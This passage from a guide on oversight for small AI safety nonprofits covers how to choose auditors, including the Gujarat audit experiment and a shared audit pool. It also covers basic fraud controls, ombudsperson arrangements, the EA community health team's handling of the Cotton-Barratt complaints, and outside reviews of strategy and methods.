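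An audit of the example group wouldn't reveal an overstated grant result either, because auditors don't repeat experiments. If the group misled the public about a model's dangers, the accounts would show only the cost of printing the report. Bullying might appear as a settlement payment or high recruitment costs, and the ledger could record both accurately. The accounts also wouldn't show whether a test the group spent three years on was useful.

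Donors can also misunderstand which organisation the auditor examined. According to FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency*, the research nonprofit spent most of 2022 as a project of a fiscal sponsor that publishes audited accounts. A sponsor's auditor gives an opinion on the sponsor as a whole and may sample few or none of any one project's payments. A sponsored project can ask the sponsor for a monthly list of the project's transactions and have one of the project's advisers check them.

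### Who chooses and pays the auditor

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the usual arrangement, in which the organisation under audit chooses the auditor, pays the fee and receives the report. An auditor who wants the work again next year therefore has an incentive to keep the client happy. This is the client-pays problem. Even without a bribe, the auditor may accept a weak explanation of the accounts from a chief executive who could hire someone else.

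Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence from credit ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011) studied companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

A large audit firm should feel little pressure to please a client that pays it $15,000, since the fee isn't worth risking its licence. The pressure is stronger on an auditor who works alone and relies on the client for a tenth of her income. Before hiring an auditor, a board can ask how much of the auditor's income would come from the organization.

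It is better for the outside directors to choose the auditor than for the chief executive or the main funder to do so. Having the funder hire the auditor would take the choice away from the chief executive, but the grant officer who recommended the group may not want to learn that its finances are a mess, and the funder might have the auditor look closely at its own grant and ignore the rest. The funder should receive the signed report when the board does. Neither the funder nor the chief executive should be able to ask for changes to the auditor's conclusions, though managers should have a chance to correct errors of fact.

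New York law provides a good model. According to FindLaw, a New York nonprofit that must file an audit has to let its board or an audit committee of independent directors hire the auditor. Only independent directors may take part in the discussion or the vote. In groups with revenue above $1 million, they must also discuss the audit plan with the auditor beforehand and ask afterwards about weak controls, limits on the auditor's access to information, and serious disagreements with management. The legal definition of independence is looser than the strict test for outside directors, so the example group should give this job to Director E rather than Director B.

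### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested what happens when clients lose control of their auditors. Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit yearly environmental audits. Each factory hired its own auditor, who was supposed to measure its air and water pollution three times a year. Auditors needed fresh certification every two years and could lose it for false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

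The experiment covered 473 plants around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900 at the time, which was enough to cover the work and a small profit.
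3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The researchers also sent the colleges to recheck readings at some of the control plants, to measure how honest auditors were under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For fine particles in the air, they reported 93% of plants as compliant, but 59% of the rechecked readings were over the limit. Many of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

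Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass, which cut false passes from about 29% of readings to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants in the new system, so the change can't be explained by better auditors joining it.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than control plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Part of that difference comes from a few very dirty control plants. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to 0.14 or 0.11, though the researchers had good reason to think those readings were genuine. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose.

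The researchers tested the four parts only together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay mattered, but every auditor in the new system got it at the same time and other things could have changed that year. The parts also support each other. An auditor who expects random rechecks but needs the client to rehire her still gains from being lenient, and one who is randomly assigned but paid too little can't afford to do the work properly.

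The state's pollution regulator found the results convincing and adopted random assignment and rechecks in January 2015, according to 3ie, an organisation that funded the study.

### A shared audit pool for ten groups

Small AI safety groups could copy much of this by buying their audits together. Nobody appears to have tried this, so the following is a design to test, with illustrative prices. Ten groups the size of the example group sign a three-year agreement and pay into a common pool in advance. An organization with no ties to the ten groups or their main funders runs the pool. It could be a state association of nonprofits or a university accounting department.

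The neutral body invites at least three audit firms at a flat fee of $15,000 per group. For each group, it rules out any firm with a tie to that group and draws lots among the rest. Each firm keeps its clients for the full three years, because an auditor spends much of the first year learning how a client works. A group that objects to its auditor must give written reasons, which the neutral body judges.

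If each auditor tests 50 payments per group, a second accountant rechecks ten of them, chosen at random, against the original bank records and invoices. The neutral body holds back $1,500 of each fee until the recheck is finished, then pays it if the auditor's notes match the documents, whether or not the auditor found problems. Gujarat's pay bands wouldn't work here because three firms are too few to rank and divide into quarters.

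| Cost | Calculation | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 10 groups × $15,000 | $150,000 |
| Rechecks | 100 payments × half an hour × $200 an hour | $10,000 |
| Neutral body | 100 hours × $100 an hour | $10,000 |
| Total | | $170,000 |

Each group would pay $17,000, or 0.85% of its income. This is $2,000 more than it would pay for a separate audit at the same fee. The firms might offer a discount for several clients with similar books, but that would defeat the purpose if it led them to skimp on the work.

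Spending the extra $2,000 gives a fair chance of catching a careless or lenient auditor. If five of the 50 payments at one group were improper and the auditor passed them all, rechecking ten payments at random would have a 69% chance of including at least one improper payment. If the same firm made the same errors at three groups and each had ten payments rechecked, the chance of catching it at least once would be about 97%.

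Under New York law, each board is still responsible for retaining its auditor every year, so the independent directors would have to vote to accept the firm the neutral body drew. A lawyer should check the agreement before anyone signs. Several of the ten groups will probably share a main funder. That funder could pay part of the cost, but it should commit the money for all three years at the start and have no say in which firm audits which group.

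### What would not carry over from Gujarat

The engineers could take a second sample from the same chimney and compare the two numbers. An accountant can recheck a payment in a similar way, but cannot do this for many of the judgements in an audit, such as whether a group has divided a salary fairly between two grants. Paying auditors for accuracy might even lead them to spend too much time on payments that someone can recheck and too little on those judgements. The system would not cover overstated research results.

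Gujarat also had a regulator that could close a plant or cut off its electricity. In the year before the study, about one plant in ten had its utilities disconnected at least once, so plants had a reason to clean up once the regulator began to receive honest reports. An audit pool can only expel a member, but the agreement could strengthen this penalty by requiring the neutral body to tell a group's funders and board if the group refuses its auditor or leaves early.

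Membership would be voluntary, so the groups with the most to hide would be the least likely to join. Funders could make joining a condition of their grants, but this would give them more power over groups that already depend on them. The benefit could also be much smaller than in Gujarat, because licensed accountants answer to professional bodies and may approve false figures far less often than Gujarat's auditors did. Ten groups are too few to measure the benefit.

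The pool makes the most sense for groups that already have to buy audits and whose boards have few outside directors. A group with three good outside directors can get much of the benefit at no extra cost by letting those directors hire the auditor.

### Basic controls for a group of three

A three-person group with an income of $750,000 may not need an audit, but it can still lose money to fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) based on a survey of its members, covers 2,402 cases investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median loss was $126,000 in organisations with fewer than 100 employees, the highest of any size group. Among nonprofits of all sizes it was $69,000, the lowest of any type of organisation. A $69,000 loss would be 9% of this group's yearly income.

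These figures come from frauds that a certified examiner investigated. They can't be used to estimate how often fraud happens, and they probably leave out many small thefts that groups dealt with quietly. ACFE acknowledges that its cases don't represent all occupational fraud. The category of fewer than 100 employees also includes companies many times larger than an AI safety group. ACFE's well-known estimate that organisations lose 5% of revenue to fraud is the opinion of its members, who investigate fraud for a living.

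Some patterns in ACFE's data are still useful. Frauds by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for other employees, so a group shouldn't exempt its founder from its controls. A typical fraud lasted 12 months before detection. Tips uncovered 43% of cases, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Missing or overridden controls contributed to more than half of the frauds. ACFE also reports smaller losses where organisations had controls such as surprise audits, but careful management could explain both the controls and the smaller losses, just as it could explain the link that Harris and colleagues found between audits and fewer thefts.

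The most useful control for a group of three is to require two people for every payment, one to enter it at the bank and another to release it. Most business accounts can enforce this. In an ACFE survey reported by Insurance Journal (2008), more than a quarter of small-business frauds involved tampering with cheques, which commonly happens where the same person handles every step of a payment. ACFE's 2020 survey found that cheque and payment tampering was four times as likely in organisations with 100 or fewer employees, according to Security Magazine. A director should approve the chief executive's own expenses, since an employee would find it hard to refuse them. Company cards need low limits because card spending happens before anyone can approve it.

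Two friends can approve each other's payments without checking them, so a director should also see the bank statements. An outside director is the best choice, and a close friend of the chief executive would be the least suitable. The bank should send the statements directly to the director, or provide a login that can view the account but not move money, because statements that pass through the chief executive first are easier to alter. Twenty minutes a month is enough to look for unfamiliar payees, round sums, transfers to personal accounts and payments just under an approval limit. Once a quarter, the director could pick five payments without warning and ask for the invoices. These checks take about six hours a year in total.

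With an outside bookkeeper, the people who spend the money are not the ones who record it. Each month, the bookkeeper should match every payment to an invoice and check the accounts against the bank balance, but she should not be able to release payments. She also needs the director's phone number and clear permission to use it, because she may have doubts about the chief executive who signs her contract. At an illustrative $400 a month, she would cost $4,800 a year.

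The last step is to have the outside auditor report to the board. In the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025, the auditor's report is addressed to the board of directors, but addressing a report to the board does little to make an audit independent if a chief executive chose the auditor and is the only person who talks to her. A director should sign the engagement letter, receive the report directly and spend half an hour alone with the auditor each year. The director can ask which documents were slow to arrive, whether anyone asked the auditor to change a conclusion, and what she would check next if she had another day.

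A review would cost this group perhaps $6,000, and New York would require one if the group were registered there. With the bookkeeper, the total is $10,800 a year, or 1.4% of income. If that is too much, the group can start the two approvals and the director's monthly check this week for almost nothing.

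## Giving staff an ombudsperson

Staff often know about bullying or misleading grant reports that an audit would miss. They then have to decide whether to speak up, usually without knowing what will happen if they do. An ombudsperson gives them someone to talk to in confidence before, or instead of, making a complaint.

An ombudsperson inside an organisation does not represent anyone, so the title is misleading. It comes from a Swedish word for "representative", according to the American Bar Association's *Resolution 503* (2026). Many governments have ombudsmen who investigate complaints from the public, which is a different job with more power.

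### The four standards

Ombudspersons in companies, universities and nonprofits generally follow four standards: independence, impartiality, informality and confidentiality. The International Ombuds Association's *IOA Standards of Practice Revisions For Community January 2026* (2026) shows the existing wording alongside a proposed revision, and the two are mostly consistent.

An independent ombudsperson reports to the highest level of the organisation, controls the role's budget, and decides whether and how to take up a concern. Someone who also runs personnel or compliance would struggle to meet this standard, because those jobs require them to act on what they hear.

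An impartial ombudsperson has nothing to gain or lose from the outcome. They can press for a fair process, but they can't argue that the researcher is right and the founder wrong. Under the existing standards, they should also decline any matter in which they may have a conflict of interest. The January draft dropped that sentence. Because AI safety is a close-knit field, a group should write the rule into its charter, the document that sets out the ombudsperson's terms.

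Informality means conversations are voluntary and off the record. The ombudsperson makes no business decisions, takes no part in disciplinary cases, carries out no formal investigations and can't accept formal notice of a complaint on the organisation's behalf. An employee whose legal rights depend on telling her employer about the complaint by a certain date therefore has to tell someone else as well.

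Confidentiality covers the caller's identity as well as what they said. Under the proposed wording, an ombudsperson may disclose this information only if there seems to be an imminent risk of serious harm, the caller gives permission, the law expressly requires it, or the ombudsperson has to answer a formal accusation of professional misconduct.

American law only weakly supports an ombudsperson's promise of confidentiality. The American Bar Association acknowledges that an ombudsperson who refuses to testify may have to persuade a court, on the facts of each case, that the conversations are privileged. In February 2026 it adopted a model law that would protect these conversations, and is urging every state to pass it. The International Ombuds Association reports that ombudspersons face growing demands to disclose confidences in lawsuits. A group should tell its staff that the ombudsperson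 will resist such demands but could lose.

Staff also need to know how the role differs from others they might turn to:

| Person | Acts for | What happens after you tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources | The employer | They may have to act, even if you ask them not to |
| Hotline operator | The employer | They pass your report to whoever the employer has named |
| Investigator | Whoever hired them | They gather evidence and report what they find |
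| The employer's lawyer | The employer | They may tell the employer's leaders |
| Your own lawyer | You | They keep it secret and advise you on your rights |
| Ombudsperson | Neither side, though the employer pays | They explain your options and normally act only with your permission |

### One concern about a founder

Suppose the founder and chief executive of the example group tells the foundation that a new test catches hidden misbehaviour in 90% of trials. A researcher who ran the trials remembers 60%. Her concern might go through the system like this:

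1. She calls the ombudsperson from her own phone. Before she gives any details, the ombudsperson explains the limits of confidentiality.
2. The ombudsperson asks what she saw herself, what she heard from others, and whether there could be an innocent explanation, such as a later set of trials. The ombudsperson keeps no lasting record, so she should write her own dated account. She should talk to a lawyer before copying any of the group's files.
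3. They discuss her options. She could ask the founder about the figure, take it to an outside director, make a formal complaint, or wait. The ombudsperson explains who would learn her name in each case, and she chooses.
4. She lets the ombudsperson speak to Director E without naming her. The ombudsperson suggests that the board compare grant reports with the data behind them. E checks all the recent reports, so that the check doesn't point to one researcher.
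5. If E's check settles nothing, the researcher can send the outside directors a written complaint. They hire an investigator, and the ombudsperson takes no part in the investigation.
6. If the founder later drops her from a project, she can go back to the ombudsperson to discuss what looks like retaliation. The board can protect her only if it hears about this from her or with her permission.

The ombudsperson may not rule on which figure is right or speak for the researcher at a hearing, and needs her permission to warn the foundation in a way that could identify her. If the researcher is too frightened to let anyone act, the ombudsperson may know that the group is misleading a funder and be unable to stop it. The standards allow action that protects her identity, but that is hard when only two people have seen the data.

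The charter should give examples of what does and doesn't count as an imminent risk of serious harm, so that the ombudsperson doesn't have to work out the boundary during a crisis. For example, it might count if an evaluator decided to hide that a model due for release next week can help people make weapons, but a flattering grant report wouldn't count.

### Organisations whose leaders went badly wrong

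A leader who controls a reporting system can stop it from working. For Wise, Gooen and Donald's *2023 project on reforms in EA*, Julia Wise spoke with about eight people who had worked for, or sat on the boards of, organisations that changed leaders after something went seriously wrong. Some of the organisations belonged to the effective altruism movement and others had only loose ties to it.

One organisation whose leader treated staff badly had whistleblowing policies, but staff found them hard to use against the leader, who controlled the process. One leader managed who talked to whom, so key staff took a long time to learn that others shared their concerns. One board, which included staff, approved decisions that the leader had already settled in informal discussions.

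An ombudsperson whom the leader hires and can fire would be no better than those whistleblowing policies. An independent one could do more to reduce the isolation of staff who have concerns. The ombudsperson can't tell one caller about another, but can ask each caller whether they would like to meet anyone who raises the same worry. If both agree, they can discuss it with each other.

The interviewees also suggested anonymous staff surveys whose results go straight to the board, and putting a single director in charge of the problem, preferably one who has fired people before. One interviewee proposed a lawyer for the board who doesn't report to the chief executive, but wasn't sure this would always be worth the cost.

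These were informal conversations with a handful of people, all from organisations that had gone wrong, so they can't show how often similar policies worked elsewhere. Not every accusation was sound, either. One interviewee described an employee who called a leader toxic and dangerous but got no support from the board or other staff. The interviewee thought keeping the leader was the right decision.

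### Three arrangements for a small group

The cheapest arrangement is to name an outside director as the person staff can approach. A group with a staff liaison on its board has already done this. The director knows the organisation and can put a problem on the board's agenda herself. But she may have a legal duty to investigate reports of theft or misuse of assets, so she can't promise an ombudsperson's confidentiality, and she might later have to vote on the complaint. The International Ombuds Association's *Unpacking the Revised SOPs* allows people with other duties to act as ombudspersons but doesn't recommend it. It would be more honest to call the director a staff contact than an ombudsperson.

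A group could instead pay an outside ombudsperson a retainer, a regular fee for being available. Firms such as MWI provide ombudspersons under contract. A third option is for several groups to share an ombudsperson.

*Ombuds Annual Report 2025*, by Smythe and Smith, records 33 cases and 51 visits for the association's own ombudspersons that year, up from 16 cases and 35 visits in 2024. The ombudspersons spend about 10 hours a month on the role. If that is their combined time and it was the same in both years, each case took roughly four to eight hours, including time spent on publicity and reports.

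Nobody knows how many people at a small AI safety group would call an ombudsperson in a year. If each employee had a 10% chance of doing so, the example group could expect 0.8 cases a year and would have none in 43% of years. Ten such groups could expect eight cases a year, which would take 30 to 60 hours in total. The prices below are also illustrative, at $100 an hour for a director and $200 for an ombudsperson, so a group should get at least two quotes.

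| Arrangement | Hours a year | Yearly cost to each group | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named outside director | 10 | $1,000, or nothing if she is unpaid | Can't promise confidentiality |
| Ombudsperson on retainer | 24 | $4,800 (0.24% of the example group's income) | Too few cases to reveal a pattern safely |
| Ombudsperson shared by ten groups | 120 in total | $2,400 (0.12%) | May know people on both sides of a dispute |

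Most of the money pays for an ombudsperson to be available. They can use their spare hours to meet staff, because people rarely call someone they have never heard of. A third of Smythe and Smith's cases in 2025 followed the association's annual conference. A shared ombudsperson could visit each group once a year and talk to every employee alone for 15 minutes, so that nobody stands out by having a private conversation.

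Even so, anonymity is hard to protect among eight people. A complaint about the chief executive must have come from one of the other seven, and if only two researchers knew the disputed figure, he has an even chance of guessing which one spoke. He could also learn from an itemised bill that somebody called, so the group should pay a flat fee that doesn't change with use.

Reporting patterns, normally an important part of the job, is harder still. Suppose the ombudsperson reports a concern only after three employees have called. If each employee independently has a 10% chance of calling in a given year, the example group would reach three callers in about 4% of years. A bad founder would prompt more calls, but the ombudsperson might still have to wait a long time before reporting.

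Sharing an ombudsperson makes this easier, because the ombudsperson could tell all ten boards that staff at several groups were worried about how leaders described results to funders, and each board could then check its own reports. Smythe and Smith did something similar when they told the association that some members found its decisions about committees and awards unclear or inconsistent. They didn't identify anyone or judge the decisions.

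For these reasons, sharing an ombudsperson is probably the best choice for groups of this size. The groups also need a deputy for cases in which the ombudsperson knows someone involved, or in which employees of two member groups are in dispute. The ombudsperson and the deputy should both come from outside AI safety. They don't need to understand the research to help someone decide what to do about a dishonest report.

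### The community health team

Effective altruism has had a kind of shared service since 2015. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and supports local groups, employs a community health team that people can contact anonymously. *Contact people for the EA community* (Wise, Low and Darnell, 2024) describes how the team advises organisers on conflicts, talks to people about the effects of their behaviour, and keeps some people out of events after serious problems. The team has four community liaisons, including Catherine Low.

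The team hears about people across many organisations, so it can notice when someone causes trouble at one and then moves to another, which a single group's ombudsperson would probably miss. But the team has no authority inside an independent nonprofit, and AI safety researchers with no ties to effective altruism may never think to contact it.

The team also does things an ombudsperson wouldn't. In 2024 the organisers of a summer camp in Germany sent the team a list of applicants, and the team gave them information about one of them. Low said the team had told the organisers the decision was theirs, but accepted that they might still have felt pressured. Warnings like this can protect people from someone with a history of misconduct, but they can also harm an applicant who never learns what the team said about her and so can't correct it.

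The most serious objection is that the team can't police its own employer. Wise, who works on the team, and Gooen wrote in *Further possible projects on EA reform* (2023) that nobody should expect a team to police its bosses or main funders correctly. The team also can't promise full confidentiality, because it may have to share information about misconduct by staff at its parent organisation, Effective Ventures.

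#### The Owen Cotton-Barratt complaints

In 2021 a woman told Wise that Owen Cotton-Barratt had behaved inappropriately towards her several years earlier. By then he was a trustee of the British charity that housed CEA. He was also a friend of Wise, who told the woman so. They went ahead because neither could think of a better option. Wise spoke to Cotton-Barratt and some of his colleagues, and he apologised to the woman.

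Wise did not alert the full boards of Effective Ventures until February 2023, after TIME magazine had described Cotton-Barratt without naming him. He resigned that month. The British charity's trustees, including Zabel, Beckstead and McCauley, announced that an outside law firm would investigate his behaviour and the team's response.

In January 2024 the boards of Effective Ventures published their finding that Cotton-Barratt had on multiple occasions expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was. Some of this happened after Wise had told him such behaviour was inappropriate. In at least one case he kept trying to contact someone who had asked him to stop. The boards banned him from Effective Ventures activities for two years. He called the overall picture broadly accurate and said he deeply regretted his actions, though he told the boards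 that the finding about repeated contact confused him.

The boards found no clear evidence that friendship had biased Wise's response. But the team had no formal way to hand over a case when a caseworker had a conflict of interest, and no policy on when to tell the boards. Wise's manager, Nicole Ross, had only partial information. The boards also thought the team should have done more to follow up with at least one of the women. They considered disciplining team members but decided against it because the mistakes were unintentional and not serious enough to warrant it.

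Wise was friends with Cotton-Barratt and had to investigate him even though he was a trustee of her own employer. An ombudsperson with no ties to him or his charity would have avoided both problems. Independence alone wouldn't have got the information to the boards, since an ombudsperson also normally needs permission to pass it on. Wise later said she didn't think she and the woman had discussed telling the board. A good ombudsperson would have raised that option at the start and asked again when other cases came to light.

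#### Changes since the case

Wise apologised and said she wished she had asked the women for permission to consult a colleague or hand the case over. The team now usually has more than one person look at a case, especially if it involves someone powerful. It also treats more situations as conflicts of interest, and it set out to build a system that flags when different caseworkers receive complaints about the same person. The boards told the team to write policies on conflicts and escalation for their lawyers to approve.

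These changes deal with friendship better than with the team's dependence on its employer. For complaints about Effective Ventures' leaders, the team planned to ask an outsider for an independent view, but it wasn't sure that someone suitable would always be willing. CEA's 2023 update *Community Health & Special Projects* mentioned that the team might leave CEA. CEA was still part of Effective Ventures when it published *Building sustainable momentum*, its report on 2025. EA Funds, a grantmaker, joined CEA in summer 2025, according to CEA's *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program*. Someone who hopes for a grant from EA Funds now has another reason not to complain about CEA.

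For a small AI safety group, the team is a useful second contact, particularly for concerns about someone who works with several organisations, but it shouldn't be the only contact.

#### Alternatives to the team

Wise and Gooen suggested having a separate person or network handle complaints about the team's own leaders and funders. They noted that this overlapped with a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum for an ombudsperson for the movement. They also warned that several similar projects had gone poorly because the people running them burned out or made decisions that others thought were bad. The team had looked for people who had good judgement and did not depend on the movement's main institutions, and had found very few. A paid professional from outside the movement would be easier to find, and someone acting only as an ombudsperson would not have to make the kind of decisions that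 others had objected to.

Newer services cater to AI workers. Psst, a nonprofit that began in 2024, lets tech workers store concerns in an encrypted digital safe. The AI Whistleblower Initiative helps people at AI companies get advice from independent experts. Both are mainly for company insiders, so a nonprofit's employee would need to ask whether they would take her case. Neither replaces an ombudsperson who knows how the organization's board works.

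### What research shows

There is very little evidence that ombudspersons reduce misconduct. Nobody appears to have run a trial comparing small organisations that were given an ombudsperson with others that had none. The International Ombuds Association's *Resources for Practicing Ombuds* describes an effectiveness project that is collecting ombudspersons' reports, brochures and surveys for a training course and toolkit. The project may help ombudspersons explain their work, but it won't measure what would have happened without them.

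Case counts are also hard to interpret. Smythe and Smith, whose cases doubled in a year, suggest that more people may simply have heard of the service. A rise could also mean that the organisation has more problems, or that staff trust the ombudsperson more. Ombudspersons destroy identifying records, which protects callers but makes it hard for researchers to find out what happened to them.

Indirect evidence is more encouraging. Tips uncovered more of the frauds in ACFE's data than any other method, so making it easier for employees to speak up seems worthwhile. But those tips had to reach someone who could investigate, which an ombudsperson can't do.

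A shared ombudsperson costs $2,400 a year, so a group can reasonably try one without better evidence. It could survey staff anonymously each year, with the answers going only to the outside directors, and ask whether they know how to reach the ombudsperson and would call with a concern about the chief executive. If most say no, the arrangement isn't working, even if there have been few complaints.

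### Terms for the contract

The example group's charter and contract could include these terms:

1. **Term.** The outside directors appoint the ombudsperson for a single term of three years. Because the contract can't be renewed, the ombudsperson has no reason to go easy on anyone to keep it.
2. **Dismissal.** Only the outside directors can end the contract early. They must give written reasons and tell the staff.
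3. **Payment.** The group pays a flat fee a year in advance. The chief executive can't reduce it or see who has used the service.
4. **Route past the board.** If a concern involves the outside directors, the ombudsperson can take it, with the caller's permission, to a named outsider.
5. **Outside authorities.** No contract or policy stops anyone from going to a regulator, the police or a funder.
6. **Investigation.** Any one outside director can hire an investigator, and so can the named outsider. The group sets aside $15,000 for this, which they can spend without the chief executive's approval.

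The named outsider could be a member of the panel that decides grants when too many directors have conflicts. The example group badly needs this person, because the second term would currently let Director E dismiss the ombudsperson alone. Until the group recruits more outside directors, she should need the named outsider's agreement to do so.

Letting the ombudsperson hire the investigator directly would involve the ombudsperson in a formal process and undermine the standard of informality. Staff might also hesitate to call someone who could start an investigation. Under the last term, the ombudsperson can instead tell a caller who has the power to start one and how to ask.

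At an illustrative $300 an hour, $15,000 would buy 50 hours of an investigator's time, enough to interview all eight staff and check the relevant documents. The investigator should report to whoever appointed them and give the accused person a fair chance to respond. In the Cotton-Barratt case, only the boards and their legal teams saw the full report, and it left out the detailed interview notes to protect the people interviewed. A group of eight has even more reason to do the same.

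## Getting outsiders to review strategy and methods

An investigator can find out whether the example group misled the foundation about a result, but it takes a strategy review to judge whether the result mattered and whether the plan would do any good even if all its figures were true. If the reviewers also look at the group's conduct, this check addresses misconduct justified by the mission more directly than any other. An auditor sees what the group paid for and an ombudsperson hears what staff choose to tell, but a reviewer can ask the chief executive why the work matters so much, how sure he is, and what he would be willing to do for it.

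### Premises and means

Reviewers should ask separately whether the plan's assumptions are sound and whether its methods are acceptable. One assumption might be that companies will act on the group's test results. The methods include how the group describes its results, treats its staff and handles dangerous findings.

Reviewers who judge strategy and methods together tend to let their view of the strategy decide their view of the methods. If a chief executive convinces them that his test could prevent a catastrophe, they may be forgiving about how he described it to the foundation. Whoever judges the methods should therefore set aside the group's estimate of its own importance. They could divide that estimate by a thousand and check whether their answer changes. If an act seems acceptable only at the original estimate, the reviewers should be worried.

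### Writing down the plan

Before anyone can review a plan, the group has to write down its theory of impact, the chain of claims that connects its work to less harm in the world. Each claim needs its current evidence and an observation that would change the group's mind. The example group's might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence so far | What would change our mind |
|---|---|---|
| Our test catches models that hide misbehaviour | Our own trials on three models | It misses most cases in a set built by someone else |
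| Companies will act on the results | One company asked for a second test | No company changes a decision within 18 months |
| Publishing the test helps more than it harms | None | A developer can train a model to pass the test and still misbehave |

The staff should then put a probability on each claim, assuming that the earlier ones hold. If the probabilities are 70%, 40% and 60%, the whole plan has about a 17% chance of working (0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6). That may still be a good bet for $2 million a year, but a chief executive who talks as if success were likely should have to explain why his view differs from the estimate. Staff should write down their figures privately before comparing them, or the junior ones will tend to copy the chief executive's.

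### Choosing reviewers, including one who disagrees

Three reviewers would suit the example group. A methods reviewer should have built similar tests. A conduct reviewer could come from research ethics or a regulator. The third should be a sceptic who rejects the group's main premise, perhaps because she thinks AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, or that safety tests mostly help companies look responsible.

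Experiments suggest that a person who really disagrees is more useful than a colleague asked to play devil's advocate, though many groups would rather ask the colleague. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of an assigned devil's advocate, and the sincere dissenter prompted more and better ideas than any of them. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tended to look for information that favoured the option they already preferred, and including someone who preferred another option reduced this bias more than assigning a devil's advocate did.

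A dissenter can improve a group's decision even when the dissenter is wrong. For *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt and four colleagues asked 135 three-person groups to make a hiring decision. Each member had different facts about the candidates, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling those facts. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong favourite hardly ever succeeded. Groups that started out divided did significantly better, even when nobody's first choice was correct.

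Results from meta-analyses are more mixed. Schwenk (1990) found that an assigned devil's advocate still led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone, so a group that can't find a real sceptic should at least assign someone to argue the other side. But De Dreu and Weingart (2003) found that teams that disagreed more about their work tended to perform worse (a correlation of −0.23). De Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012) reviewed 116 studies of 8,880 groups and found no strong link overall, though the link was more favourable among top management teams and where disagreements about the work stayed separate from personal conflict.

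An outside sceptic who delivers a report and leaves should cause less personal conflict than a permanent dissenter on a staff of eight. But the laboratory tasks lasted hours and often had a right answer, so nobody knows how much a sceptic would improve a three-year research plan.

The chief executive can suggest names and point out conflicts of interest, but someone else should make the final choice. In the example group, Director E would choose, with the agreement of the outsider named in the ombudsperson's contract. Candidates should answer the same questions about ties as a new director. Wise and Gooen warned that many consultants are mediocre, even at large firms, and that they can be very expensive. They suggested estimating how likely a proposed investigations team would have been to detect known past problems. Director E could adapt this by giving each candidate the papers from an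 old failure, without revealing how it ended, and asking what looks wrong.

A 2022 contest shows why insiders shouldn't decide which criticism matters. The effective altruism movement offered prizes for criticism of itself. One entry, *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest*, warned of the risks of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. Its author used a pseudonym for fear of career damage. The entry won nothing, and FTX collapsed that November.

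### What ten days would buy

The three reviewers could divide ten working days between them as follows:

| Work | Who | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Read the plan, recent grant reports and past criticism | All three | 3 |
| Recalculate one important result from the raw data | Methods reviewer | 2 |
| Interview all eight staff alone, 45 minutes each | Conduct reviewer | 1 |
| Write the best case against the main premise | Sceptic | 1 |
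| Agree on the findings and write the report | All three | 3 |

If the reviewers charged $150 an hour, they would cost $12,000. Staff might spend 60 hours finding documents and answering questions, which comes to $7,500 at the group's average cost per employee. Ten hours of E's time at $100 an hour adds $1,000. The total is $20,500, or about 1% of the group's annual income. If the group repeats the review every two years, the average cost per year is half that.

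A ten-day review is small by the field's standards. METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took nearly 140 working days, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The example group's reviewers can examine only a few claims closely, so they should begin with the one that would damage the plan most if it were false.

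Outside reviewers will learn more from documents that already exist than from a presentation written for them. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models, METR received existing internal materials and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. The materials included an unredacted draft of a critical review by one of Anthropic's own teams. The example group could similarly share its raw trial data, the drafts of its grant reports, and any emails in which staff argued against the plan.

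### Access and publication terms

In late 2026, AI companies and evaluators published many of their agreed terms for much larger reviews. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, office space and access similar to its own risk team's. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It can require redactions within categories of sensitive information set in advance, but it also decides what falls into those categories.

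Other evaluators get less access. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, described three levels of access. At the lowest, Anthropic chooses what the evaluator sees, and the evaluator needs its approval to publish. At the two higher levels, evaluators can publish without approval and say whether they think a redaction was justified.

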